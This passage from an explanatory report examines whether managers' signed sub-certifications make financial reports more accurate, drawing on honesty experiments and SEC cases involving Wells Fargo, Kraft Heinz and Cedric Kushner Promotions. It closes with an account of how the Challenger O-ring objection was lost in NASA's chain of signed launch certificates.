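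Kristal and colleagues also pointed out a flaw in the insurance study. Before anyone signed the new form, the customers assigned to sign at the bottom averaged about 75,000 miles on their odometers, compared with about 60,000 for those assigned to sign at the top. Random assignment of so many customers should have produced nearly equal averages. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes published research, later presented evidence of fraud in the insurance data. A team of anonymous researchers had uncovered most of that evidence. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*). A later Data Colada post, *Clusterfake*, also examined the first laboratory experiment.

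The failure of this research does not show that signatures are useless, because nearly all of the studies compared people who signed first with people who signed last. Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about signing compared with not signing. They knew of two laboratory comparisons between a signature at the bottom and no signature. Neither found a difference, but one comes from the retracted paper. The other had people roll a twelve-sided die twice and report the total, with more lottery tickets for higher totals. Honest reports would have averaged 13. People who signed first averaged 14.76 and people who did not averaged 14.48, so both groups exaggerated by similar amounts.

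Field evidence on adding a signature is mixed. Kristal and colleagues describe a test in Guatemala in which an extra signature prompt before a tax form did not increase tax collection, though everyone still signed at the end. In an American test, vendors who saw a signature prompt at the start of a form declared higher median sales than vendors who saw none, but the published account gives no further statistics. Laboratory experiments have found that people cheat less if they make an honesty pledge before a task than without one. A promise in January to keep honest books is a pledge of that kind, but managers sign sub-certifications in April, after the books are closed. On this evidence, a declaration's position on the form deserves no credit from an auditor.

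A smaller set of experiments did compare signing with not signing in a business setting. CPA Practice Advisor's *How Self-Certification Fosters Employee Honesty* (2016) describes experiments by Nicole Ang and Mandy M. Cheng at UNSW Australia. Graduate business students played managers who had promoted a project and had to decide whether to continue it. If the project was failing, ending it would hurt the manager but probably help the company. Some participants initialed a short form accepting responsibility for the decision, while the others only checked a box. The researchers told all 103 participants in the main experiment that nobody else could see the information about the project, and told those who initialed the form that nobody would review it.

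Among participants with a failing project, 53% of those who initialed the form ended it, compared with about 29% of the rest. This is the best direct evidence that signing makes managers more careful, but the sample is small. Fifteen signers chose to continue, which implies that only about 32 had a failing project.

In a second stage, the researchers told participants that a year had passed and the project was still failing. Fourteen of the fifteen signers who had continued it the first time did so again. People who had continued without signing were significantly less likely to repeat their choice. Ang and Cheng attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs or acting against one's own, which people can reduce by repeating their earlier choice. Quarterly sub-certifications seem especially prone to this problem, because a division controller who signed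 for inflated revenue in June has to contradict her own signature to report the truth in September.

Ang and Cheng ran another experiment in which participants knew of a 5% chance that internal auditors would review their decision and report to their superior. Signing had no significant effect, and the researchers concluded that self-certification does not work in combination with formal monitoring. If so, sub-certification would not make managers more careful, because internal and outside auditors monitor them all year. But the experiment had only 49 participants, about 25 in each group, so it would probably have missed a difference as large as the one in the main experiment. Signing had a benefit when participants were not monitored, but it remains unproven whether that benefit persists under monitoring.

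How careful managers are may also depend on what they expect to answer for. Psychologists distinguish accountability for an outcome, such as whether a revenue figure proves right, from accountability for the process used to reach it. In experiments on judgment, people who expected to explain their process have often weighed evidence more carefully than people who expected to answer only for the result, although this varies with the task. A manager who signs a form saying "the accounts are correct" is answering for an outcome. In the specimen, the division controller describes her process when she states that she relied on a count she did not attend. Her superior can ask her about that the same day, whereas an error in the accounts may not surface for years, when she may have left the company.

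### Chief executives after a restatement

A company restates its earnings when it corrects accounts it has already published, so a restatement is a natural occasion to ask who takes the blame. In *The certification effect of new legislation*, Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2023) studied whether companies replaced their chief executives after announcing a restatement. They used some companies' temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from a key provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

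Complying with a strict law may reassure investors and others that a company is sound, and so reduce the pressure on it to act after misconduct, even though one might expect a stricter law to increase that pressure. The researchers call this a "certification effect", meaning the reassurance that comes from complying, whoever signs the reports.

Their results fit the second view. After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive following a restatement, while companies subject to all of its provisions became 26% less likely to do so. These changes are relative, so if companies had previously replaced 20 of every 100 chief executives after a restatement, exempt companies would now replace 29 and the others about 15.

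Pozner and colleagues conclude that chief executives bear less blame where the law was meant to make them more accountable. Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since stricter controls might catch errors while they are still small, and a small restatement gives a board less reason to dismiss anyone. The study also compares companies by the rules that applied to them, not by whether their managers signed sub-certifications. It supports the suspicion that formal compliance can shield a chief executive, and a full set of clean sub-certifications might reassure a board in the same way, but the study is not evidence about sub-certifications themselves.

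### A trial that could settle the question

It would be difficult to test whether signing makes managers more careful by comparing companies that use sub-certifications with companies that don't. Researchers would have to find out company by company which ones use them, and EY's survey suggests that few listed companies do without them. Those few may differ from the rest in size or management quality. Counting restatements could also mislead, because a company that looks harder for errors will find more of them. Known failures, such as the false sub-certifications at Wells Fargo and Kraft Heinz, don't show how many errors other sub-certifications prevented.

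A randomized trial inside several companies would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign plants to three groups. Accountants in the first group would report as they do now, by phone and in meetings, without a form. Those in the second would answer a written questionnaire, and those in the third would answer the same questionnaire and sign it. If the unsigned questionnaire reduced errors as much as the signed one, the benefit would come from the questions, and the signature would add only legal weight.

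Auditors who did not know which plant belonged to which group would then repeat a sample of each plant's checks and count the errors. They would also need to record corrections made before the forms came back, because errors that accountants fix when asked to sign would not appear as exceptions. The researchers could also randomly choose which plants' superiors sign and see whether their subordinates report wrongdoing less often, which would test the finding of Lowe and colleagues outside a hypothetical scenario.

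Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that auditors find a serious error in 10% of the quarterly plant accounts that come with an unsigned questionnaire, and that signing would halve this to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

sets of quarterly accounts, or almost 1,300 for the three groups. The invented manufacturer has twelve plants and produces 48 sets a year, so it would need 27 years. Twenty companies of its size could finish in six quarters, or somewhat longer in practice, because one plant's accounts tend to resemble each other from quarter to quarter and so carry less information than the formula assumes. A single company that is about to introduce a new form could still learn something by starting at half of its plants, chosen by lot,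 a year before the rest.

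## Who is held responsible when a signature proves false

How carefully a manager checked before signing usually becomes known only after a report proves wrong and investigators obtain the drafts, emails and warnings the manager had at the time. The SEC pursued senior managers at two large companies, Wells Fargo and Kraft Heinz, partly over their sub-certifications, and has published detailed accounts of both cases. It also sued the chief executive of a much smaller company, the boxing promoter Cedric Kushner Promotions, who had relied on one subordinate's spoken assurance.

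When the SEC sues in federal court, its complaint contains allegations that it would have to prove at trial. An order in an administrative proceeding can contain the SEC's own findings, but in a settled case those findings rest on an agreement. People who settle usually neither admit nor deny the SEC's claims. All four executives in the Wells Fargo and Kraft Heinz cases settled on those terms, so no trial tested the SEC's account of what they knew.

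### Carrie Tolstedt's nine signatures

Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's Community Bank, which served households and small businesses and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Wells Fargo told investors that it grew by selling existing customers more of the products they needed. As evidence, it reported a "cross-sell metric", an average of about six products per household. The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Tolstedt alleges that high sales targets led thousands of bankers to sell products that customers had not authorized or did not want, and that the metric included these products. The bank usually closed an empty checking account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay in the count for up to four years.

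Every quarter the division's controller sent Tolstedt the draft report and pointed out the passages relevant to her. She then signed a sub-certification addressed to the chief executive and the chief financial officer. It declared that, to her knowledge, neither the information from her division nor the draft report contained a material untruth or omission. The form she signed in August 2014 also stated that she understood the two officers were relying on her. The SEC considered nine of her sub-certifications false, from August 2014 to August 2016. According to the dates in the complaint, she signed the last one three days after she was due to leave her post.

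The SEC based its claim about her knowledge on what she had heard, written and ordered. In late 2013 she told senior managers that unused products should drop out of the metric automatically or "never get into the count". Her division did not regularly remove them, and with her approval it sometimes delayed removals to soften the effect on the reported figure. A banker who resigned in June 2014 wrote to her about "rampant practices to manipulate numbers". During 2015 she had her own staff separate the products customers used from those they did not.

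In January 2016, Tolstedt and her team proposed a new metric to the chief executive and the chief operating officer that would count only products in active use. For the third quarter of 2015, it came to 5.17 products per household, almost one-sixth below the 6.13 Wells Fargo had reported. Not every inactive product was unauthorized, since a customer may ask for a debit card and never use it. But the company had told investors that it counted products customers used, and Tolstedt's staff had helped write a letter telling the SEC the same thing a year earlier. On February 24, 2016, she signed for an annual report that reported 6.11 products per household and did not mention inactive products.

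The passages the SEC quotes from her forms are general conclusions. A question about how many of the counted products customers had used in the past six months would have required a number, and by November 2015 her team had data showing that more than 10% were inactive. She might still have answered falsely, but she could not have done so just by signing the usual text.

Investors never see a sub-certification, so the SEC had to connect hers to something they did see. It alleged that she knew from long experience that her signature would lead the company to publish the information about her division. It charged her with fraud and with aiding the company's violations, and claimed that she "knew, or was reckless in not knowing" that the statements were false. The complaint also covered her answers to analysts at investor conferences in 2014 and 2016, where she explained the metric's weakness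 without mentioning sales misconduct, so it is impossible to tell what consequences she would have faced for the sub-certifications alone.

Tolstedt settled two and a half years later. According to the SEC's *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle* (2023), she agreed to pay a $3 million penalty, give up $1,459,076 in gains plus $447,874 in interest, and never again serve as an officer or director of a public company. She neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the settlement still needed a court's approval when the SEC announced it.

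### Why her signatures did not protect John Stumpf

John Stumpf was Wells Fargo's chief executive and chairman. He settled in November 2020, on the day the SEC sued Tolstedt. The SEC's *In the Matter of John G. Stumpf* (2020) found that he had relied on sub-certifications from Tolstedt and others when he certified the company's reports, and that his reliance on senior officers' assurances was "unreasonable". The reason becomes clear when the warnings he received are set beside the reports he certified:

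| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2013 | The *Los Angeles Times* reports forged signatures and unauthorized accounts. Tolstedt's team tells Stumpf that the bank fires about 1,000 bankers a year for sales misconduct. |
| Apr–May 2015 | The chair of the board's risk committee complains to him about two presentations by Tolstedt. The City of Los Angeles sues the bank. |
| June 2015 | The bank's main regulator informs him that it considers management of sales practices weak. |
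| Aug 5, 2015 | Stumpf certifies the second-quarter report. |
| Oct 2015 | Outside consultants tell the board that the sales goals conflict with the bank's message about customer relationships. |
| Nov 4, 2015 | Stumpf certifies the third-quarter report. |
| Dec 2015 | Two directors recommend that he replace Tolstedt. |
| Jan 2016 | Tolstedt's team shows him the figure of 5.17 beside the reported 6.13. |
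| Feb 24, 2016 | Stumpf certifies the annual report, with the metric at 6.11. |

He certified two more quarterly reports in 2016, again with a sub-certification from Tolstedt for each.

When Tolstedt's team showed Stumpf its draft for the risk committee in May 2015, he replied that the directors would want more, including the number of accounts opened without customers' knowledge. After Tolstedt's second presentation, he took the inquiry away from her and gave it to the chief risk officer. That makes it harder to defend his reliance in August on her word that the report was accurate.

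He could also say that his own people had misled him. The SEC found that the Community Bank's leaders played down the misconduct, blamed it on individual bankers and failed to inform him fully of the risks. It still held him responsible, because he "failed to ascertain that the assurances he received were credible and accurate". By February 2016 he had seen the figures on inactive products himself and didn't need Tolstedt to report them. An officer can rely on a subordinate's signature for facts he lacks, but not as a reason to ignore what he already knows.

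The SEC's case against Stumpf covered five reports, beginning with the second quarter of 2015, while its case against Tolstedt covered nine, beginning a year earlier. The difference fits the idea that an officer may trust a division head until people outside the division give him good reason not to. The order against Stumpf does not explain its starting date, however, and negotiations or time limits on penalties may also have affected it.

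The SEC found that Stumpf had violated two provisions of the Securities Act that require only negligence, and it did not accuse him of knowing that the reports were false. He agreed to pay $2.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. His board had already taken far more from him. In 2016 and 2017 the directors made him forfeit unvested shares worth about $41 million and took back earlier awards of about $28 million. They were responding to the sales scandal as a whole, not to his certifications in particular.

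When the SEC (2020) announced the two cases, its enforcement director, Stephanie Avakian, said it would pursue executives who certify misleading statements "despite warnings to the contrary". Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog on public companies, concluded that officers should question sub-certifications when there are clear warning signs. Wells Fargo itself had earlier agreed to pay $3 billion to settle with the SEC and the Justice Department, including $500 million for investors.

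### Klaus Hofmann and the supplier contracts

Kraft Heinz, a food company formed by a merger in July 2015, had promised investors large cost savings. Klaus Hofmann ran its procurement division, which buys ingredients and packaging, and part of his bonus depended on how much the division saved. The SEC (2021) alleged that employees in the division disguised the terms of supplier contracts so that the company could record savings too early.

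The most common device in the complaint's examples was a payment employees called a "prebate". A supplier paid the company up front in return for a commitment to buy in later years. Accounting rules required Kraft Heinz to spread the saving over those years. One packaging supplier agreed to pay $3.5 million for a three-year contract, so the company could count only about a third of it in the first year. But the new contract, which Hofmann approved and signed, described the money as a payment for purchases made in 2015, and the company counted all of it that year.

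Some deals saved nothing. In 2017 a sugar supplier paid Kraft Heinz $2 million, which it was to recover through higher sugar prices over three years. The complaint also describes "price phasing", in which a supplier cut its price for a few months and then raised it to recover the difference. Kraft Heinz recorded the reduction as a saving although it owed the money back.

The accountants relied on the division's signatures. Hofmann and others signed approval forms that were supposed to give the company's controllers the main terms of each contract. He also signed a sub-certification that the division's financial statements for the first three quarters of 2018 were accurate and complete. These sub-certifications were supposed to confirm that every material transaction and agreement had been properly recorded. That is more specific than the wording the SEC quoted from Tolstedt's forms, but it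 still left Hofmann to decide what counted as proper recording.

Hofmann had reason to doubt at least one large deal in that period. In 2018 a cardboard supplier offered a $4 million price reduction and $7.5 million in other benefits in exchange for a five-year contract extension, and it could take back part of the money if Kraft Heinz was late in meeting its obligations. According to the complaint, Hofmann received a presentation with these terms and discussed the wording with the supplier's chief executive. He then approved a contract that did not link the payments to the extension or to the supplier's right to take money back, although he understood that the controllers would rely on it. The company recorded most of the savings in the three quarters that he certified.

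Kraft Heinz used Hofmann's sub-certification to prepare its own written assurances to its outside auditors. The SEC charged him under a rule that prohibits officers and directors from making materially false statements to the company's auditors, or causing others to make them. If a company passes on the content of a sub-certification, the manager who signed it can become responsible for misleading people outside the company whom he never spoke to, even if he thought the form was only for internal use.

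In June 2019 Kraft Heinz restated its accounts and corrected $208 million in savings from 295 transactions. The SEC attributed only about 59 of these transactions, worth roughly $50 million, to the procurement division's misconduct, and the remaining corrections were for other accounting errors. The misconduct had begun in late 2015, more than two years before the period covered by the sub-certification. The SEC's case against Hofmann therefore also depended on the contracts he had approved and on warnings he had received before 2018.

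His superior was Eduardo Pelleissone, the chief operating officer, who sat on the disclosure committee. In a settled order against Pelleissone and the company, the SEC found that he had "unreasonably approved" financial statements that he should have known were false. He had also pressed the division to meet unrealistic savings targets. His case suggests that a disclosure committee member can be held responsible for approving a report, much as a manager can for signing a form.

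The SEC (2021) announced what each of them agreed to pay:

- The company agreed to a penalty of $62 million.
- Pelleissone agreed to a penalty of $300,000 and to give up $14,211.31 in gains and interest.
- Hofmann agreed to a penalty of $100,000 and to a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, subject to a court's approval.

None of the three admitted or denied wrongdoing. Mondaq's *Manufacturer and Former Executives Settle SEC Charges for Expense Management Misconduct* reports a larger penalty for Hofmann than the SEC does. NYU SEED's database entry *Eduardo Pelleissone* lists $12,500 for the gains alone, which agrees with the SEC's total if the rest of that total was interest. Kraft Heinz said it had fully repaired the weaknesses in its controls by 2020.

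The SEC announced no charges against the chief executive or the chief financial officer who had certified the restated reports. Hofmann's sub-certification may have helped protect them, or they may have had no warnings like those Stumpf received. The published documents do not establish the reason.

### The boxing promoter who did not read the report

The case against Cedric Kushner Promotions is an early example of an officer relying on a subordinate's assurance, though it involved no sub-certification. The company had six full-time employees and had to file its annual report by May 20, 2003, to keep its shares listed. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2004), the company's auditors told the chief executive, Cedric Kushner, several times that day that they had not finished. The company filed anyway at about 9:45 that evening, with forged electronic signatures on two auditors' reports. Its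 cash flow statement showed that operations had used $5.6 million, when the correct figure was $846,433.

Steven Angel, a 27-year-old director, worked with the auditors and checked filings before Kushner signed them. He brought Kushner the report and the certification and told him both were ready. The SEC alleged that Kushner signed them without reading either and took no steps to check them, "relying instead on nothing more than Angel's representation". The SEC held that a certifying officer had a duty to review the report and take reasonable steps to check its accuracy. Because Kushner had done neither, the SEC argued, he knew the accounts were false or was reckless in not knowing.

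The auditors had told Kushner that the audit was incomplete, so the complaint does not establish how much an officer must do when nobody has warned him. A signed form from Angel would hardly have helped him, because it would have contradicted what he had heard a few hours earlier. A careful officer would have called the auditors before signing.

A subordinate can face charges without signing anything. Angel signed neither the report nor the certification, but the SEC alleged that he knew the auditors had not consented and obtained Kushner's signature anyway. According to Compliance Week, the SEC charged him both as a primary violator and with aiding Kushner and the finance officer, James DiLorenzo. The SEC's *Boxing Promoter Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc. and its Founder and Namesake* records that Kushner and the company settled late in 2005 without admitting or denying the allegations.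 DiLorenzo also settled, agreeing to a penalty and a temporary ban.

Lawyers at the time expected the case to matter beyond its unusual facts. In *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), Ken Winer of the law firm Foley & Lardner thought the SEC would probably have sued over conduct this bad even without the certification. But he read the complaint as a signal that a chief executive needs more than a senior officer's general assurances. He also fully expected the certification to lead to cases the SEC would not otherwise have brought. Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, observed that the SEC could apply the same charge to much less serious conduct.

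### Knew, was reckless, or should have known

The SEC described each executive's fault in different words, and the differences have legal consequences. Fraud under the main antifraud provision, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness is much more than carelessness. It means, roughly, that the risk of misleading investors was so obvious that the person was aware of it or must have been. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. "Should have known" describes negligence, not a separate grade between negligence and recklessness. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the SEC needs to prove only negligence under Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act.

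| Person | Fault | Form of the claim | Ban as officer or director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstedt | Knew or was reckless | Allegation, settled in 2023 | Permanent |
| Stumpf | Should have known | Finding in a settled order | None in the order |
| Hofmann | Negligent, should have known | Allegation, settled when filed | Five years |
| Pelleissone | Should have known | Finding in a settled order | None announced |
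| Kushner | Knew or was reckless | Allegation, settled in 2005 | SEC sought a permanent one |

This table is not a reliable measure of what each person knew. Some of the allegations against Hofmann sound worse than negligence. For example, he allegedly wrote to a senior executive about aligning on a "story" that the procurement staff would tell the controller about a supplier's payments. But his fraud charges rested on negligence, and he agreed to settle at the outset. So did Stumpf and Pelleissone, whereas Tolstedt did not settle at first and faced charges of knowing or reckless fraud. The SEC may have had stronger evidence against her. It may also have accepted the milder charge from the others in return for settling.

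The emails and presentations behind each charge are more informative to an auditor than the charge's label, because they show which facts reached the signer before the signature. If an executive received a presentation on June 3 and signed a contrary statement on June 10, those dates stay the same however lawyers later describe the executive's state of mind.

### How rarely the SEC enforces the certification itself

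The prediction that certifications would produce many new cases has mostly failed. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found that over more than two decades the SEC brought relatively few cases under Rule 13a-14, which puts the Section 302 certification into practice, and almost none against the chief executives and chief financial officers of the large companies in the S&P 500. Most of the SEC's targets ran small companies like Kushner's.

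*Unflexed Muscle*, the two researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing a chief executive or chief financial officer of violating the rule, an average of fewer than five a year. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024.

Cases based on the certification alone are rarer still. The researchers found no case in which the SEC charged an officer only with negligence in certifying, and apparently just one in which it charged only a knowingly false certification. In the other cases, the SEC usually added the certification claim to a fraud charge. It settled many certification claims based on negligence, but if an officer contested the claim in court, it then charged fraud under Section 10(b).

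Zito had reached a similar conclusion in a 2007 article. He reviewed the SEC's actions over the previous five years and concluded that it was disinclined to pursue Section 302 violations unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. The agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible because Zito advised companies, while the Steinbergs want stricter enforcement.

The rule lets the SEC sue an officer over a false certification, so a lack of legal power does not explain its restraint. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit confirmed this power in a case against Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that had since closed, who had disputed it (McLaughlin and Cohn, 2016). JD Supra reports that the SEC also demanded the two men's bonuses and stock profits under Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley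 Act, which applies when misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts. The court held that officers can owe this repayment even if the misconduct was not their own. Clean sub-certifications are little help against such a claim, because the claim does not depend on what the officer knew.

Steinberg and Steinberg conclude that the SEC has made a deliberate policy choice and that the certification requirement has not achieved what Congress intended. Their count of cases supports the first conclusion better than the second. Fear of the certification may have made officers more careful, so that fewer needed prosecuting. The number of false certifications the SEC could have pursued is also unknown, so a low number of cases does not show what share went unpunished.

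Counting charges under Rule 13a-14 also leaves out some people who were penalized over a false certification. Stumpf's certifications were central to the order against him, but it did not charge him under that rule. The SEC can usually bring a case over a false report under other provisions, some of which require only negligence, so it has little need to charge the certification separately.

That explanation doesn't fully account for the difference between large and small companies. At a company with six employees, the chief executive hears directly from the auditors, and it is easy to prove what he knew. At a large company, several layers of managers may stand between him and the false figure, each of whom has signed an assurance that nothing is wrong. Sub-certifications could be one reason the SEC so rarely charges officers at large companies. Other possible reasons are better controls,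 better lawyers and the expense of suing a large company's executives, and the study's figures cannot separate their effects.

### What a sub-certification does to blame

The SEC pursued both Tolstedt and Stumpf over the same five Wells Fargo reports. Tolstedt's signature made her answerable too, but it did not release Stumpf. An officer who relies on a sub-certification may share the blame, and perhaps face a milder charge, but he keeps his own duty. Critics who see sub-certifications as a way to pass responsibility down are therefore only partly right about the law.

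The milder charge may still benefit an officer considerably, and under Section 906 the same written assurances may prevent prosecution altogether. Stumpf faced a finding of negligence, but Tolstedt's signatures were only one of several assurances he had received, and the order does not state that they affected the choice of charge.

A signed sub-certification records what the manager vouched for and on what day. If it also states that the certifying officers will rely on it, as Tolstedt's did, the manager can hardly claim later to have thought it was a formality. Section 302 binds only the certifying officers, and the SEC charged Tolstedt and Hofmann under other provisions, covering fraud, company records and, in Hofmann's case, statements to auditors. A manager charged under those provisions can still face a ban or a large penalty.

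Refusing to sign would not have protected Tolstedt, who had spoken to investors herself, or Hofmann, who had approved the contracts. A signature adds most to the exposure of a manager whose only link to the false report is the sub-certification.

These cases also give little reason to think that the SEC would charge a plant accountant over an honest mistake. It pursued executives who ran large divisions and who, by its account, had received many warnings. Lower-level employees risked being fired instead. Wells Fargo fired more than 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between 2011 and 2016, years before the SEC charged anyone at the top. Stumpf's own inquiries in 2015 focused largely on how many bankers the company had dismissed, which didn't show whether the reported metric was right.

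An officer's reliance on a sub-certification is weakest when the signer's own conduct is in doubt. In 2015 the question at Wells Fargo was whether Tolstedt was describing her division honestly, and another signature from her could not settle it. In such a case the officer needs evidence from someone who does not report to the signer, or a record the signer could not have altered.

Suppose the chief executive of the invented manufacturer gets a letter from the valves customer refusing to pay any of the disputed $1.9 million. A week later the division controller signs a clean form. If he asks her about the letter and she produces a later agreement in which the customer promises to pay in full, he has good grounds to certify the revenue, especially if his legal department confirms the agreement with the customer. If he ignores the letter and relies on her form, he is in much the same position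 as Stumpf in August 2015.

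## How an objection reaches, or fails to reach, the person at the top

According to the SEC, Tolstedt and Hofmann signed forms that they had good reason to doubt. A chain of sub-certifications can also fail when every signer is sincere, if someone below the certifying officers resolves a doubt, softens it or leaves it out of a summary. The officers then sign in good faith, and the person who saw the problem can truthfully say that he reported it.

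### Four ways to lose a doubt

Suppose an accountant at one of the invented manufacturer's plants notes on his form that a customer has sent back half an order. His division controller phones the customer, accepts its promise to reorder and marks the exception closed. She may be right, but her division's results depend on the sale, and nobody else has looked at the evidence.

A summary can also hide a doubt even when all its figures are correct. A chief executive who reads "24 of 24 forms received, two exceptions, both resolved" can't tell whether the company corrected the accounts, convinced the signers or overruled them.

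The loss of a condition is harder to notice. The treasurer signs on October 23 "provided that the bank confirms by November 3 that it will not call in our loan", and the software records a signature. Unless someone is assigned to check on November 3, the form will look the same whether or not the bank confirmed.

An objection can also be lost when a signer refuses and someone else signs instead. Suppose the head of tax will not sign for a figure she can't support, so her deputy, two months into the job, signs in her place. Replacing a signer can be legitimate, since she may be ill or wrong, but a reader can't tell from a complete list of signatures why she was replaced.

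Versions of all four occurred before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

### The certificates for Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. A joint in the right booster rocket had failed. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and rubber rings called O-rings had to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. A presidential commission investigated both the joint and the decision to launch. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a chain of written certificates with four levels:

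- At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly.
- At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed the contractors' certificates. The boosters belonged to the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.
- At Level II, the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, received an endorsement for each part.
- At Level I, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

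Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, signed the company's certificate on January 9. On January 15, the day of the final review, he and Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, signed an endorsement. Neither document mentioned any trouble with the O-rings, nor did the "several inches of paper" in the rest of the chain. The Rogers Commission thought neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's considered the risk critical, so the signatures were probably sincere.

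O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. After the January 1985 launch, the coldest until then with the rings at 53°F, engineers found that hot gas had passed a primary ring and heated the backup ring behind it. In an 18-page analysis for the next review, Thiokol warned that low temperature made such leaks more likely. The Rogers Commission found that by the time the matter reached Level I, a single chart had replaced the 18 pages. The chart omitted temperature and listed the risk as acceptable, partly because there was a backup ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup in 1982.

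### A constraint that its owner could waive

In June 1985 engineers opened a joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded the backup. Mulloy and the problem committee at Marshall imposed a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's rules, a problem with this status blocked every launch until someone resolved it or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur in flight.

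Mulloy also had the authority to waive the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The constraint worked like a condition on a signature that the same manager set and then waived each time. NASA's rules required constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any readiness review briefing.

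In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close its O-ring problems, although a permanent fix was still far from ready. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed.

Mulloy testified that the entry was a clerical error, that he had rejected Thiokol's request, and that the error had kept the constraint from coming up at Challenger's readiness review. The dates don't support the last claim very well, because the Level I review took place eight days before the closing entry, when the system showed only that Thiokol's request had arrived. The briefings for earlier flights had also left out the constraint, and no clerical error explains those omissions.

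In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage, but advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed their leak checks. The Commission concluded that this history alone should have led to repairs before the next flight. A warning can therefore reach the top and still have no effect if it comes with an assurance that it is safe to continue.

### The evening before the launch

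On January 27 the forecast for the next morning was far below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers in Utah objected to the launch. They first raised their concerns with Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m., Florida time. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, understood them to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions for the right people to look into. Lovingood advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to.

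A longer conference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. Mulloy then asked for the view of Kilminster, who signed for the boosters. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either, so the sign-off chain was working at that point.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, explained that cold would stiffen the rings and slow their sealing. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he couldn't.

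The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. Among all flights, damage occurred on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies.

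Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other executive then decided in favor of launching. They gave weight to tests in which a damaged ring sealed even with a piece cut out of it, but those tests did not address Boisjoly's concern that a cold ring would seal too late.

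Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready, but Lund later testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had already done all he could. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it to Florida and Alabama.

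It is less clear whether Thiokol had to find another signer. Allan McDonald, who directed its booster project, was in Florida for the launch. WABE's *Remembering Allan McDonald* describes signing the official form as his job, and KSL NewsRadio's *Engineer who refused to approve Challenger launch dies in Ogden* (2021) reports that he refused. Mulloy testified that a signature from McDonald would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. On either account, Kilminster gave Marshall his signature a few hours after declining to recommend the launch.

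### Who had heard of the objection by morning

McDonald kept arguing after the conference. He gave Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons to postpone the launch: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and a storm that was driving away the booster recovery ships. They told him the decision was not his concern but they would pass his points on. Shortly before midnight they called Aldrich and discussed the ships and, briefly, the ice. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a Level III matter that had been resolved at that level.

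| Person | Position | What he knew of the objection before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy | Booster manager, Level III | All of what Thiokol told Marshall |
| Reinartz | Mulloy's superior | The same |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | That some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and that Thiokol now recommended it |
| Aldrich | Program manager, Level II | Nothing |
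| Moore | Head of space flight, Level I | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |

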